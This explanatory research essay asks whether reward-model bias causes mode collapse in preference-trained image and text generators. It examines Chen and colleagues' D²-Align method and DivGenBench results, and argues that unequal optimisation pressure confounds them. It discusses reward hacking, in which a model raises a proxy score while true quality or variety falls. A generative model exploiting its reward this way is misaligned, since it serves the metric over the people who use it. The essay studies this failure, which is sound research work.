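# Reward-model bias and over-optimisation: does it cause mode collapse in generative models?

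## What the hypothesis says, and the terms needed to test it

A generative model is a neural network that writes text or makes pictures. It first learns from a large collection of existing text or images to produce plausible new ones. Preference training, a late stage, then adjusts the model so that people like its outputs better. Developers cannot ask a person to judge every output during this stage, so they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would choose. They then tune the generative model to raise the scores the reward model gives its outputs.

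Models often come out of this stage with less variety than before. An image generator may give every portrait nearly the same face, or every scene the same overexposed finish. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of output (a "mode" is a peak in a distribution). *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the version it observed in image generators preference mode collapse, and traces it to the reward model's biases. If those biases are the cause, a better reward model should bring the variety back, but even a perfect one would not if the cause is the training objective, the optimiser or the data.

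### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is a set of comparisons. In the usual recipe for language models, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. To turn these choices into scores they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the chance that one output beats another to the gap between their scores:

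$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

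The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted choices, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best possible tuned model either. The model is fitted to data that record which answer won but not why people chose it. Any feature that tends to accompany winning in the data, such as length or brightness, therefore improves the fit even where people chose for some other reason.

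Reward models for images are trained on the same kind of data. PickScore, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used in *Flow-GRPO*, learned from many human choices between pictures made from the same prompt. HPS-v2.1, the main reward model in the work of Chen and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as points in a shared space. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between the picture's point and the prompt's.

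### What the tuning maximises

The score that training pushes up is the proxy reward, and the human judgement it stands in for is the true reward. Developers rarely maximise the proxy alone. They also charge the model for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

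The tuned model is π and the reference model is π_ref. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces. Training penalises this divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows harder optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model among outputs on which the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety.

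This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of an output by e raised to the power reward/β, then divides by Z, the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. A large β keeps the posterior close to the prior. As β shrinks, the reward dominates, and because it is in an exponent, modest differences in reward become large ratios of probability.

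Computing Z is impractical because it is a sum over every possible output. Training therefore approaches the solution gradually, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

One widely used method of this kind is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of the older PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO needs an extra network to estimate how good an output to expect. GRPO does without it, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, by comparing several outputs for the same prompt with one another. Each output gets an advantage:

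$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four outputs score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the update makes the last output more probable and the first less probable. Scores of 4.00, 4.01, 4.01 and 4.02 give the same advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, as one of the method's side effects, that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose scores hardly differ. This could matter a good deal if the reward model is biased. If four pictures are equally good and differ only in gloss, a tiny bonus for gloss determines all four advantages.

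Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has no separate reward model at all. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the comparisons and the two models:

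$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, and h is the amount by which the tuned model's log-probability for an output exceeds the reference model's. The tuned model's own log-probabilities now serve as an implicit reward. Biased comparisons can still bias this reward, because DPO fits the same data with the same formula. For a DPO-trained model, "reward-model bias" must therefore mean a bias in the implicit reward.

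Reinforcement learning needs some adaptation for image generators because they make a picture over many steps. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real pictures, then generates a new picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A flow model learns a velocity, the direction in which to move at each moment between noise and picture. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision in a sequence that earns a reward only when the picture is finished. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) notes that this delay makes it hard to work out which steps deserve the credit. It also judges visual models more susceptible to reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does not earn a high true reward.

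Flow models raise a further difficulty because each step follows a fixed path, which leaves no random choice for training to make more or less probable. Liu and colleagues add noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged, and then apply GRPO. To save time, they use 10 steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. *DanceGRPO* (2025), published the same month, covers both diffusion and flow models in one such framework. More directly, developers can pass the gradient of the reward model's score straight into the generator, since the reward model is itself a differentiable network. Chen and colleagues do this by adding known noise to a clean picture, having the generator remove it in a single step, and scoring the result.

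### Bias, random error, over-optimisation and collapse

Discussions of reward models tend to run several different failures together. Start with the reward model's mistakes. A bias is a systematic tendency to score some attribute higher or lower than the true reward would. Random error follows no attribute: the score is too high for one output and too low for the next. (It is "random" only across outputs. A trained network repeats the same mistake on the same picture every time.)

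Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what random error does in a simple case. Let the proxy reward be the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Among outputs with proxy score x̂, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

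If the true reward X and the noise Z have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Noisier scores slow progress but never make the true reward fall. In the experiments it did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise was involved.

They attribute most of the downturn to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In their example, the longer answer is always better in the comparisons, and the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where the rule no longer holds. In a variant of the example, length and quality are correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, so a model optimised for length produces padding. Random error cannot explain either case, because the reward model always errs in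 the same direction.

A reward model can only be biased relative to a true reward, which is less well defined than the term suggests. If people prefer glossy pictures, a high score for gloss is accurate. People also disagree with each other. Korbak and colleagues cite two language-model projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. An annotator's choice may also differ from what the same person would want on reflection. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but their experiments don't address it.

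Over-optimisation means continuing to train after further increases in the proxy reward begin to lower the true reward. It concerns the quality of individual outputs, while mode collapse is a loss of variety among them, and either can happen without the other.

Suppose a language model that writes poems about rivers is trained with a reward model that overrates length. Before training, the poems run to twelve lines and deal with floods, ferries, fishing and a drowned village. After too much training, they run to sixty lines, most of them padding, and readers like them less, though the subjects and forms are as varied as before. Judged by subject and form, this is over-optimisation without collapse. But the poems have become uniform in length, so whether the model has collapsed depends on which attributes one measures.

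Suppose a model tells jokes, and its reward matches its audience's ratings exactly. One joke rates 9.1 and thirty others rate 9.0. Trained with no KL penalty, the model ends up telling the 9.1 joke every time. The true reward rose throughout training, so by definition there was no over-optimisation, yet nearly all the variety is gone. Korbak and colleagues argue more generally that maximising expected reward puts all probability on the best-scoring output, or on the few that tie for best, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They accept that one might want only the best answer in translation or summarisation, but they think a range of answers is useful there too, for instance for judging how uncertain the model is.

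Real training runs are harder to sort. Liu and colleagues tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two different rewards, without a KL penalty. When the reward was an automatic check that a picture showed the right objects in the right number, colour and place, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. When the reward was PickScore, DeQA ended at 4.16, slightly above its starting value, but the pictures converged on one style and different random starts gave nearly identical results. The first run appears to have lost quality and the second variety. The second may also have lost quality without this being detected, because the researchers suspect that PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to judge quality.

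### The hypothesis in three links

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that preference mode collapse is "driven by over-optimization along the reward model's inherent biases". The strength of the claim varies within their paper. In the introduction, they call the biases "a primary cause", which allows for others. Later, they say that optimisation "inevitably" pulls the generator towards the style that the reward model favours. One clear exception would refute the stronger claim, but the weaker one depends on how much of the collapse the biases account for.

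Their definition classes preference mode collapse as a form of reward hacking, which already places the fault in the reward. It would exclude the joke-teller above, which collapsed under a perfect reward. Testing whether the reward causes collapse requires a definition that also covers collapse with other causes, so "mode collapse" here means a loss of variety, whatever its cause.

Taken apart, the hypothesis is a chain of three links:

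1. Reward models have biases.
2. Optimisation amplifies those biases.
3. The amplification is what destroys variety.

Evidence for the earlier links does not establish the whole hypothesis. Even if an audit finds that a reward model overrates gloss, and pictures grow glossier during training, variety might be disappearing for a different reason. The river poems satisfy the first two links but not the last. For more gloss to reduce an image generator's variety in general, it must also narrow other attributes of the pictures. It may rule out alternatives directly, since a picture cannot be both glossy and a rough pencil sketch. Or it may bring other attributes with it. If most of the glossy portraits the generator produces show similar faces, then more gloss means less variety in faces. In this second case, the outcome depends on the generator's training data as much as on the reward model.

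### Three predictions

If the whole chain holds, three things should follow.

1. Different reward models should cause collapse towards different outputs.
2. Removing a bias should preserve variety at equal optimisation pressure.
3. An unbiased reward should not cause collapse.

Black and colleagues offer an early illustration of how the reward could set the direction of collapse. They tuned the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on several rewards. A predictor of aesthetic ratings turned naturalistic animal pictures into artistic drawings. A reward for small file size removed the backgrounds and smoothed what was left, while a reward for large file size filled the pictures with fine-grained noise. The reward clearly changed the images, but a change of style doesn't establish a loss of variety. Also, only the aesthetic predictor had learned from human ratings (176,000 of them, with artwork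 prominent among the top-rated images).

Another of their runs shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. They rewarded pictures for matching prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike, using a vision-language model to describe each picture and comparing the description with the prompt. Nearly all the pictures turned cartoon-like, which nobody had asked for. They suggest that the vision-language model may recognise cartoons more easily, which would be a reward bias. They also suggest that the generator may have learned from data in which animals doing such things are usually drawn, which would produce cartoons even under an unbiased reward.

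Two reward models with different random errors would also make a generator collapse towards different outputs, so that difference alone would not show bias. Bias, unlike random error, makes the direction of collapse predictable. If an audit finds that a reward model overrates gloss, the generator should collapse towards glossy outputs, and it should do the same with a second reward model that has the same bias.

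Removing a bias is the most direct test, because it intervenes on the supposed cause. The original and corrected rewards need to be compared at equal optimisation pressure, meaning that training pursues each equally hard. Otherwise, the corrected reward may simply give a weaker signal, and the generator may keep its variety only because it moved less, as it would have if the original training had been shorter. Pressure is hard to measure. The usual measure is distance from the reference model, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further, in KL divergence, than best-of-n sampling did for the same amount of optimisation. (Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.) Some changes to a model add distance without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. The number of training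 steps is little use for comparing different methods, and the proxy reward reached is little use for comparing reward models with different scales. A fair comparison therefore keeps the optimiser fixed and checks more than one of these measures.

Theoretical arguments already challenge the prediction about unbiased rewards. Korbak and colleagues' argument contradicts it for training without a KL penalty, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, extend the objection to training with a weak penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL penalty only counteracts. If these arguments are right, bias is not necessary for collapse. It could still account for most of the collapse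 at the penalties developers actually use. Testing that requires measuring how much variety a model keeps when the reward is unbiased and everything else about the training stays the same. One approach uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and another uses artificial set-ups in which the experimenter defines the true reward.

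## The image-generation experiment that proposed the hypothesis

Chen and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, released their paper in December 2025 and published it at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2026. They tuned one image generator towards the same reward model, HPS-v2.1, in four different ways and measured how good and how varied its pictures were afterwards. The generator was FLUX.1-dev (FLUX for short), an open flow model from the company Black Forest Labs.

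Two of the methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, optimised the unmodified HPS-v2.1 score. They raised it the most and lost the most variety. The other two, SRPO and the group's own D²-Align, first altered the score to cancel its biases, and kept most of FLUX's variety or added to it. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* already attributes this kind of collapse to reward-model bias. But the two pairs of methods also differ in optimiser and training length.

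### The taste for gloss

Several groups had noticed that pictures turn glossy when a generator trains on HPS-v2.1. *DanceGRPO* describes the results as "oily" and recommends adding a second reward, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt and isn't trained on preferences. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) attributes the gloss to biases in HPS-v2.1's training data.

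*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SRPO, provides the best evidence that people dislike the result. Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 with DanceGRPO and asked trained annotators to rate pictures for 500 prompts. The HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.289 to 0.297, but the share of pictures with "excellent" realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%, and the share rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.7%. A rise in the proxy reward alongside a fall in human ratings is over-optimisation. In contrast, *DanceGRPO* reports that artists consistently preferred the tuned FLUX on 240 prompts, but that study used its own prompts, and the method normally trains with the CLIP score as well.

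Chen and colleagues start from a single example. The prompt was for a picture in a minimalist style, but the generator produced an oily, over-rendered one. A person scored it low, while HPS-v2.1 scored it high. When they added the word "realistic" to the prompt and rescored the same picture, the score dropped.

The drop by itself is weak evidence of bias, because any competent measure of how well a picture fits its prompt should give an unrealistic picture a lower score once the prompt asks for realism. The disagreement with the human rater over the original prompt is better evidence. The example does show that HPS-v2.1 can detect the gloss, and that changing the prompt is enough to make the score reflect it. The score changes because HPS-v2.1 compares the picture's point with the prompt's, so moving the prompt's point changes which pictures score well.

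SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation) had already used this trick. Shen and colleagues score each picture twice, once with a wanted attribute such as realism added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and use the difference as the reward:

$$r = e_{\text{img}} \cdot (C_1 - C_2)$$

Here e_img is the picture's embedding (its point in the shared space), and C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two altered prompts. Any part of the score that doesn't depend on the wording cancels out. After training, the share of pictures with excellent realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, although the plain HPS-v2.1 score stayed at 0.289. So people can find a generator's pictures much better even when the proxy score doesn't rise. However, the study did not measure variety, and the method depends on words that are common in the HPS training data. "Painting", the most frequent, gave the best results,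 while "Cyberpunk", a rare one, gave weak results and grid-like artefacts.

### How D²-Align changes the reward

D²-Align, short for directional decoupling alignment, replaces the hand-picked words with a learned vector, b_v, which can point in any direction. Chen and colleagues argue that a vocabulary offers only a limited set of directions in which to move the prompt's embedding, and that choosing words by hand is inefficient.

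The method first shifts the prompt's embedding, e_text, in two opposite directions and rescales each result to length one:

$$e_+ = \text{normalize}(e_{\text{text}} + b_v), \qquad e_- = \text{normalize}(e_{\text{text}} - b_v)$$

It then starts from the negative version and moves towards the positive one, going past it:

$$\tilde{e}_{\text{text}} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

With ω = 1, the formula would give exactly e₊. Chen and colleagues set ω to 1.5, which overshoots e₊ by half the gap between the two, because that value gave the best results on HPS-v2.1 and PickScore. The formula comes from classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow a prompt more closely by exaggerating its effect. Shen and colleagues had proposed the same formula as a variant of SRPO, using words instead of the vector.

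The guided reward is the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and this new text embedding:

$$R_{\text{guided}} = \cos(e_{\text{img}}, \tilde{e}_{\text{text}})$$

A rough calculation makes the effect easier to see. Let u be the part of b_v at right angles to the prompt's embedding. If b_v is short, then e₊ is about e_text + u and e₋ is about e_text − u. Putting these into the formula with ω = 1.5 gives a new text embedding of about e_text + 2u, so

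$$R_{\text{guided}} \approx e_{\text{img}} \cdot e_{\text{text}} + 2\, e_{\text{img}} \cdot u$$

The first term is the original score. The second is a bonus or penalty that depends on how far the picture lies along a direction that is nearly the same for every prompt. If that direction runs from glossy to natural, the guided reward scores natural pictures higher, relative to glossy ones, than the original did.

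Training has two stages. The first changes only b_v and keeps the generator and the reward model fixed. FLUX makes a picture for a prompt, the guided reward scores it, and an update moves b_v to raise that score. This stage runs for 3,000 steps, and the benefit becomes clear after about 2,000. In the second stage, b_v stays fixed, and Chen and colleagues tune FLUX for just 20 steps to raise the guided reward, using the score's gradient directly.

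### What DivGenBench measures

Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts, to measure variety. It has 800 prompts and a separate metric for each of four attributes: faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones.

The face prompts ask for portraits and combine three ages, six ethnicities, two genders and 40 features, such as arched eyebrows. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, turns each generated face into a list of 512 numbers. The Identity Divergence Score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of faces, so a lower score means more variety, despite the name.

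The style prompts name 27 kinds of art, such as Baroque and Pointillism. The Artistic Style Coverage metric matches each generated picture to the stylistically closest painting in a large collection of real ones, then counts the different paintings matched. It estimates what this count would be for an unlimited number of generated pictures and divides that by the same figure for a separate set of real paintings. A score of 1 would mean that the generated pictures cover as wide a range of styles as the real paintings. FLUX scores only 0.179 before any preference training.

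The layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three sandwiches on a white table. A detector draws boxes around the objects in several pictures made from the same prompt. The Spatial Dispersion Index is one minus the average overlap between matching boxes, so a higher score means more varied arrangements. A box with no counterpart in the other picture counts as zero overlap. This is a flaw, because miscounting then raises the score, as when a generator draws two sandwiches in one picture and four in the next.

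The tone prompts use 18 keywords for brightness, contrast and saturation, such as "low key" and "neon colors". The Photographic Variance Score is the sum of the standard deviations of these three properties across the pictures.

Only the layout metric compares pictures made from the same prompt. The other three pool pictures from prompts that explicitly ask for different things, and Chen and colleagues say that the benchmark tests the ability to follow diverse instructions. A generator that drew only one picture for each prompt could still do well on faces, styles and tones if it followed the prompts. Those metrics could therefore miss the collapse that Liu and colleagues saw with PickScore, where different random starts gave nearly the same picture. DivGenBench does detect a real loss, since someone who asks for a black-and-white photograph and gets the usual bright, polished image can no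 longer get something the generator could once produce. But low scores may mean that the generator no longer follows certain words in its prompts, which is slightly different from producing a narrower range of pictures for one prompt.

### The results

The table gives the HPS-v2.1 score and the four variety metrics for every run. Arrows show which direction means more variety.

| Training reward | Method | Steps | HPS-v2.1 | Faces ↓ | Styles ↑ | Layouts ↑ | Tones ↑ |
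|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FLUX | – | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| HPS-v2.1 | DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| HPS-v2.1 | Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| HPS-v2.1 | SRPO | 20 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| HPS-v2.1 | D²-Align | 20 | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| HPS-v2.1 with b_v | DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
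| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | DanceGRPO | 300 | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | Flow-GRPO | 300 | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | SRPO | 20 | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | D²-Align | 20 | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.418 |

With HPS-v2.1 as the only reward, both GRPO methods reduced variety on all four metrics. Flow-GRPO reached the highest score but cut FLUX's style coverage by three quarters and its tonal range by more than half. In the sample pictures, the GRPO-trained models give nearly the same face to people described very differently in the prompts. They also fail to produce dark or black-and-white images when prompted, or to draw familiar characters such as Iron Man. D²-Align raised the HPS-v2.1 score a little over half as much as Flow-GRPO did, but its images were more varied than those of the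 untuned FLUX on all four metrics.

Other measures also got worse as the GRPO methods raised the proxy. On GenEval, which checks automatically whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, FLUX scored 0.663, DanceGRPO 0.522 and Flow-GRPO 0.517. D²-Align scored slightly below FLUX, at 0.636, but did better than FLUX on the CLIP score (0.323 against 0.315) and on ImageReward, another reward model (1.771 against 1.670).

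Chen and colleagues also ran two studies with 20 human evaluators each. In one, the evaluators saw unlabelled pictures from FLUX and the four tuned versions, in random order, for 100 prompts. They chose D²-Align's picture as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Its lead was clearest on detail, where it received 61.7% of the choices and SRPO came second with 16.5%. It also won on colour, but less clearly, with 29.0%. The evaluators therefore liked D²-Align best even though two other models had higher HPS-v2.1 scores.

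The second study used 80 sets of pictures from DivGenBench. Evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition. D²-Align came first on all four attributes, with 37.3% of the choices for style and 33.7% for tone. More important for the hypothesis, FLUX beat the GRPO-trained models on tone, with 26.7% against 10.3% for DanceGRPO and 7.7% for Flow-GRPO. On style, FLUX had 18.2% and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the automatic metrics, although the evaluators were asked to judge variety and adherence to the prompt together.

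Gloss can explain some of these losses more easily than others. A glossy picture can't be a dark photograph, but it can show an unusual face or have the sandwiches in a different corner of the table. Faces and layouts may have become less varied because FLUX's glossiest pictures happen to have similar ones, or because HPS-v2.1 is separately biased towards certain faces and layouts. The experiment doesn't show whether either explanation is right or the cause lies outside the reward.

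When CLIP was added as a second reward, variety in faces recovered to FLUX's level or better for both GRPO methods, but style coverage stayed well below FLUX's. DanceGRPO's style coverage was lower with CLIP (0.108) than without it (0.130), even though its HPS-v2.1 score was also lower. If pressure to raise HPS-v2.1 scores drove all the narrowing, easing that pressure should have increased variety in every attribute.

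The DanceGRPO run by Chen and colleagues needs some caution, because adding the CLIP reward seems not to have had its usual effect. Training on the CLIP score should raise it, but this run ended at 0.286, below FLUX (0.315) and even below the run without CLIP (0.293). *DanceGRPO* reports the expected pattern on its own prompts, with 0.405 for FLUX, 0.376 after training on HPS-v2.1 alone and 0.427 after training on both rewards. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* also found that adding CLIP brought DanceGRPO's score back up, from 0.375 to 0.389. Flow-GRPO's run with CLIP looks more normal, with a CLIP score of 0.317.

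### Does the learned vector remove a bias?

Chen and colleagues interpret b_v as a correction that suppresses the inflated scores of glossy pictures. The first stage of training doesn't directly support this interpretation. It searches for the vector that makes FLUX's pictures score as high as possible, whereas adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. This stage uses no human labels, so it has no information about which pictures people would find too glossy. The pictures also come from the untuned FLUX, before any over-optimisation.

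The rough formula above suggests that b_v instead learns the look that FLUX's pictures share. To raise the average guided reward, u should point towards whatever the HPS-v2.1 embeddings of these pictures have in common that the embeddings of their prompts lack. In the second stage, a generator trained on the guided reward earns a bonus for pictures that keep this look. On this reading, b_v works somewhat like a KL penalty, since it rewards the generator for staying near the reference model. It could well reduce gloss, because pictures from the over-trained models are glossier than FLUX's own. But it would also discourage other departures from FLUX, including those unrelated to reward-model bias.

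This is an inference from the loss function, and the experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. The closest test is an ablation (a test that removes or replaces part of a method) in which Chen and colleagues compared the learned vector with hand-picked words such as "realistic" and with no correction at all. The learned vector did better than both on every metric they plotted. The comparison with no correction is useful because it changes the reward while keeping the rest of D²-Align, but their tables of HPS-v2.1 scores and variety omit the uncorrected version. A general improvement would also fit either reading of b_v, since keeping a generator near a good reference model can improve quality too.

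Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by collecting pairs of pictures that differ only in gloss, asking people which they prefer, and checking whether the guided reward matches their choices more often than the original score does. They could repeat the test for attributes on which HPS-v2.1 already matches people's preferences. A vector that isolates the gloss bias should change how the reward ranks the gloss pairs but not the other pairs.

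### Unequal optimisation pressure

The harder problem is that the methods did not optimise their rewards to the same extent. Chen and colleagues trained DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps each, and SRPO and D²-Align for 20. They used the recommended settings for each baseline, which is normal practice for showing that a new method works better but less suitable for finding out why. In the main comparison, every method with an altered reward also uses direct gradients and trains for 20 steps, while every method with the original reward uses GRPO and trains for 300. The variety could come from any of these differences. *TMPO* (2026), for instance, traces reward hacking in image generators to the training objective.

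The step counts exaggerate the gap, since a step of direct-gradient training usually changes a generator more than a step of GRPO. Shen and colleagues saw noticeable changes in FLUX within 30 steps of direct-gradient training, but only after more than 100 steps of GRPO. At that ratio, 300 GRPO steps would equal at most about 90 direct-gradient steps, and possibly far fewer. The difference in computing time was even larger in the same study, with DanceGRPO taking 480 GPU-hours and SRPO 5.3, but much of that difference comes from the number of images GRPO has to generate and is a poor measure of how far the model moved.

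The KL penalty is another unknown. DanceGRPO omits it by default. For Flow-GRPO, Chen and colleagues say that they took the settings from a stable configuration for PickScore, but their description leaves open whether these included a KL penalty and how strong it was. This matters because a penalty prevented the PickScore collapse in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Without one, training raised the score from 21.72 to 23.41. With one, the score reached 23.31, about 94% of the gain, and the pictures stayed varied. The reward model was the same in both runs, biases included, and the scores were nearly equal. So collapse was not inevitable at that level of reward, and the proxy reward reached is a poor guide to how much variety a generator will keep. (Liu and colleagues judged variety from sample pictures and did not put a number on it.)

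The transfer experiment avoids most of these difficulties. It is the strongest evidence in the paper because only the reward changed. Chen and colleagues put the guided reward, with b_v already trained, into DanceGRPO and left its other settings, including the optimiser and training schedule, unchanged. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, and the other three metrics also improved. GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641, close to FLUX's 0.663.

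The experiment still leaves room for doubt, because the corrected reward may have changed the generator less. The version with b_v reached an HPS-v2.1 score of just 0.319, a gain of 0.009 over FLUX, which is less than a fifth of the original DanceGRPO's gain of 0.051.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation counts somewhat against this, since a reward with smaller differences between pictures doesn't automatically produce smaller updates. But the updates add up to a large change only if they keep pushing in the same direction. If b_v makes the ranking of pictures less consistent from one prompt to the next, the generator could take 300 steps and end up close to where it began. A low HPS-v2.1 score doesn't show how far the generator moved, because training optimised a different quantity. In the study by Shen and colleagues, SRPO barely changed the score, yet people saw a large change in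 the pictures. The distance from FLUX, or the guided reward before and after training, would help, but the tables for the transfer experiment report neither.

Weaker optimisation does not easily explain the variety scores either. A generator that merely changed less during training should score somewhere between FLUX and the collapsed models. But DanceGRPO with b_v scored slightly higher than FLUX on all four variety metrics, and D²-Align's lead over FLUX was larger on most of them. If the metrics really measure variety, light training cannot explain these gains, because it cannot create variety that FLUX lacked. However, three of the four metrics depend heavily on whether the generator follows instructions. Training on a score for the match between picture and prompt could improve that, at least until over-optimisation sets in. D²-Align's higher CLIP score fits this explanation. The explanation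 is less convincing for DanceGRPO with b_v, whose CLIP score was slightly lower than FLUX's (0.311 against 0.315).

Flow-GRPO trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP together reached an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343, the same as D²-Align trained on HPS-v2.1 alone. This comparison is the best answer to the objection that the methods were under unequal optimisation pressure. D²-Align's images were more varied on every metric, scoring 0.251 against 0.276 for faces (where lower means more varied), 0.253 against 0.133 for styles, 0.636 against 0.506 for layouts and 0.412 against 0.316 for tones. A difference in proxy reward therefore can't explain the difference in variety between these two runs.

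But they differ in almost everything else. Flow-GRPO had a second reward, used a different optimiser and trained for 300 steps. It may have moved much further from FLUX to reach the same score, much as reinforcement learning moved language models further than best-of-n sampling did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The comparison shows that a generator can reach an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343 without losing variety by these metrics, but the optimiser alone might have made this possible, without any correction of bias.

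### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would train FLUX separately on the original and corrected rewards, with the same optimiser, learning rate, number of pictures and KL penalty. Researchers would save each model at regular intervals and plot its variety against its distance from FLUX, and against the reward it had reached. This would show whether the corrected reward moves the model in a better direction or just moves it less far from FLUX. Weaker optimisation would be the explanation if the curves for the two rewards coincided, but not if the corrected reward preserved more variety at every distance.

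Some studies of image generators already compare methods in this way. *iADD* (2026) plots a measure of diversity and quality against the CLIP score throughout training, and summarises each method by the area under its curve. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* cites gains of 9–43% in diversity "at equivalent alignment" for OSCAR, which needs no further training. Chen and colleagues probably had much of what they needed for such a comparison. In their training curves, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO took more than 250 steps to reach a score similar to D²-Align's, so models saved around that point would have been a closer match than those from step 300.

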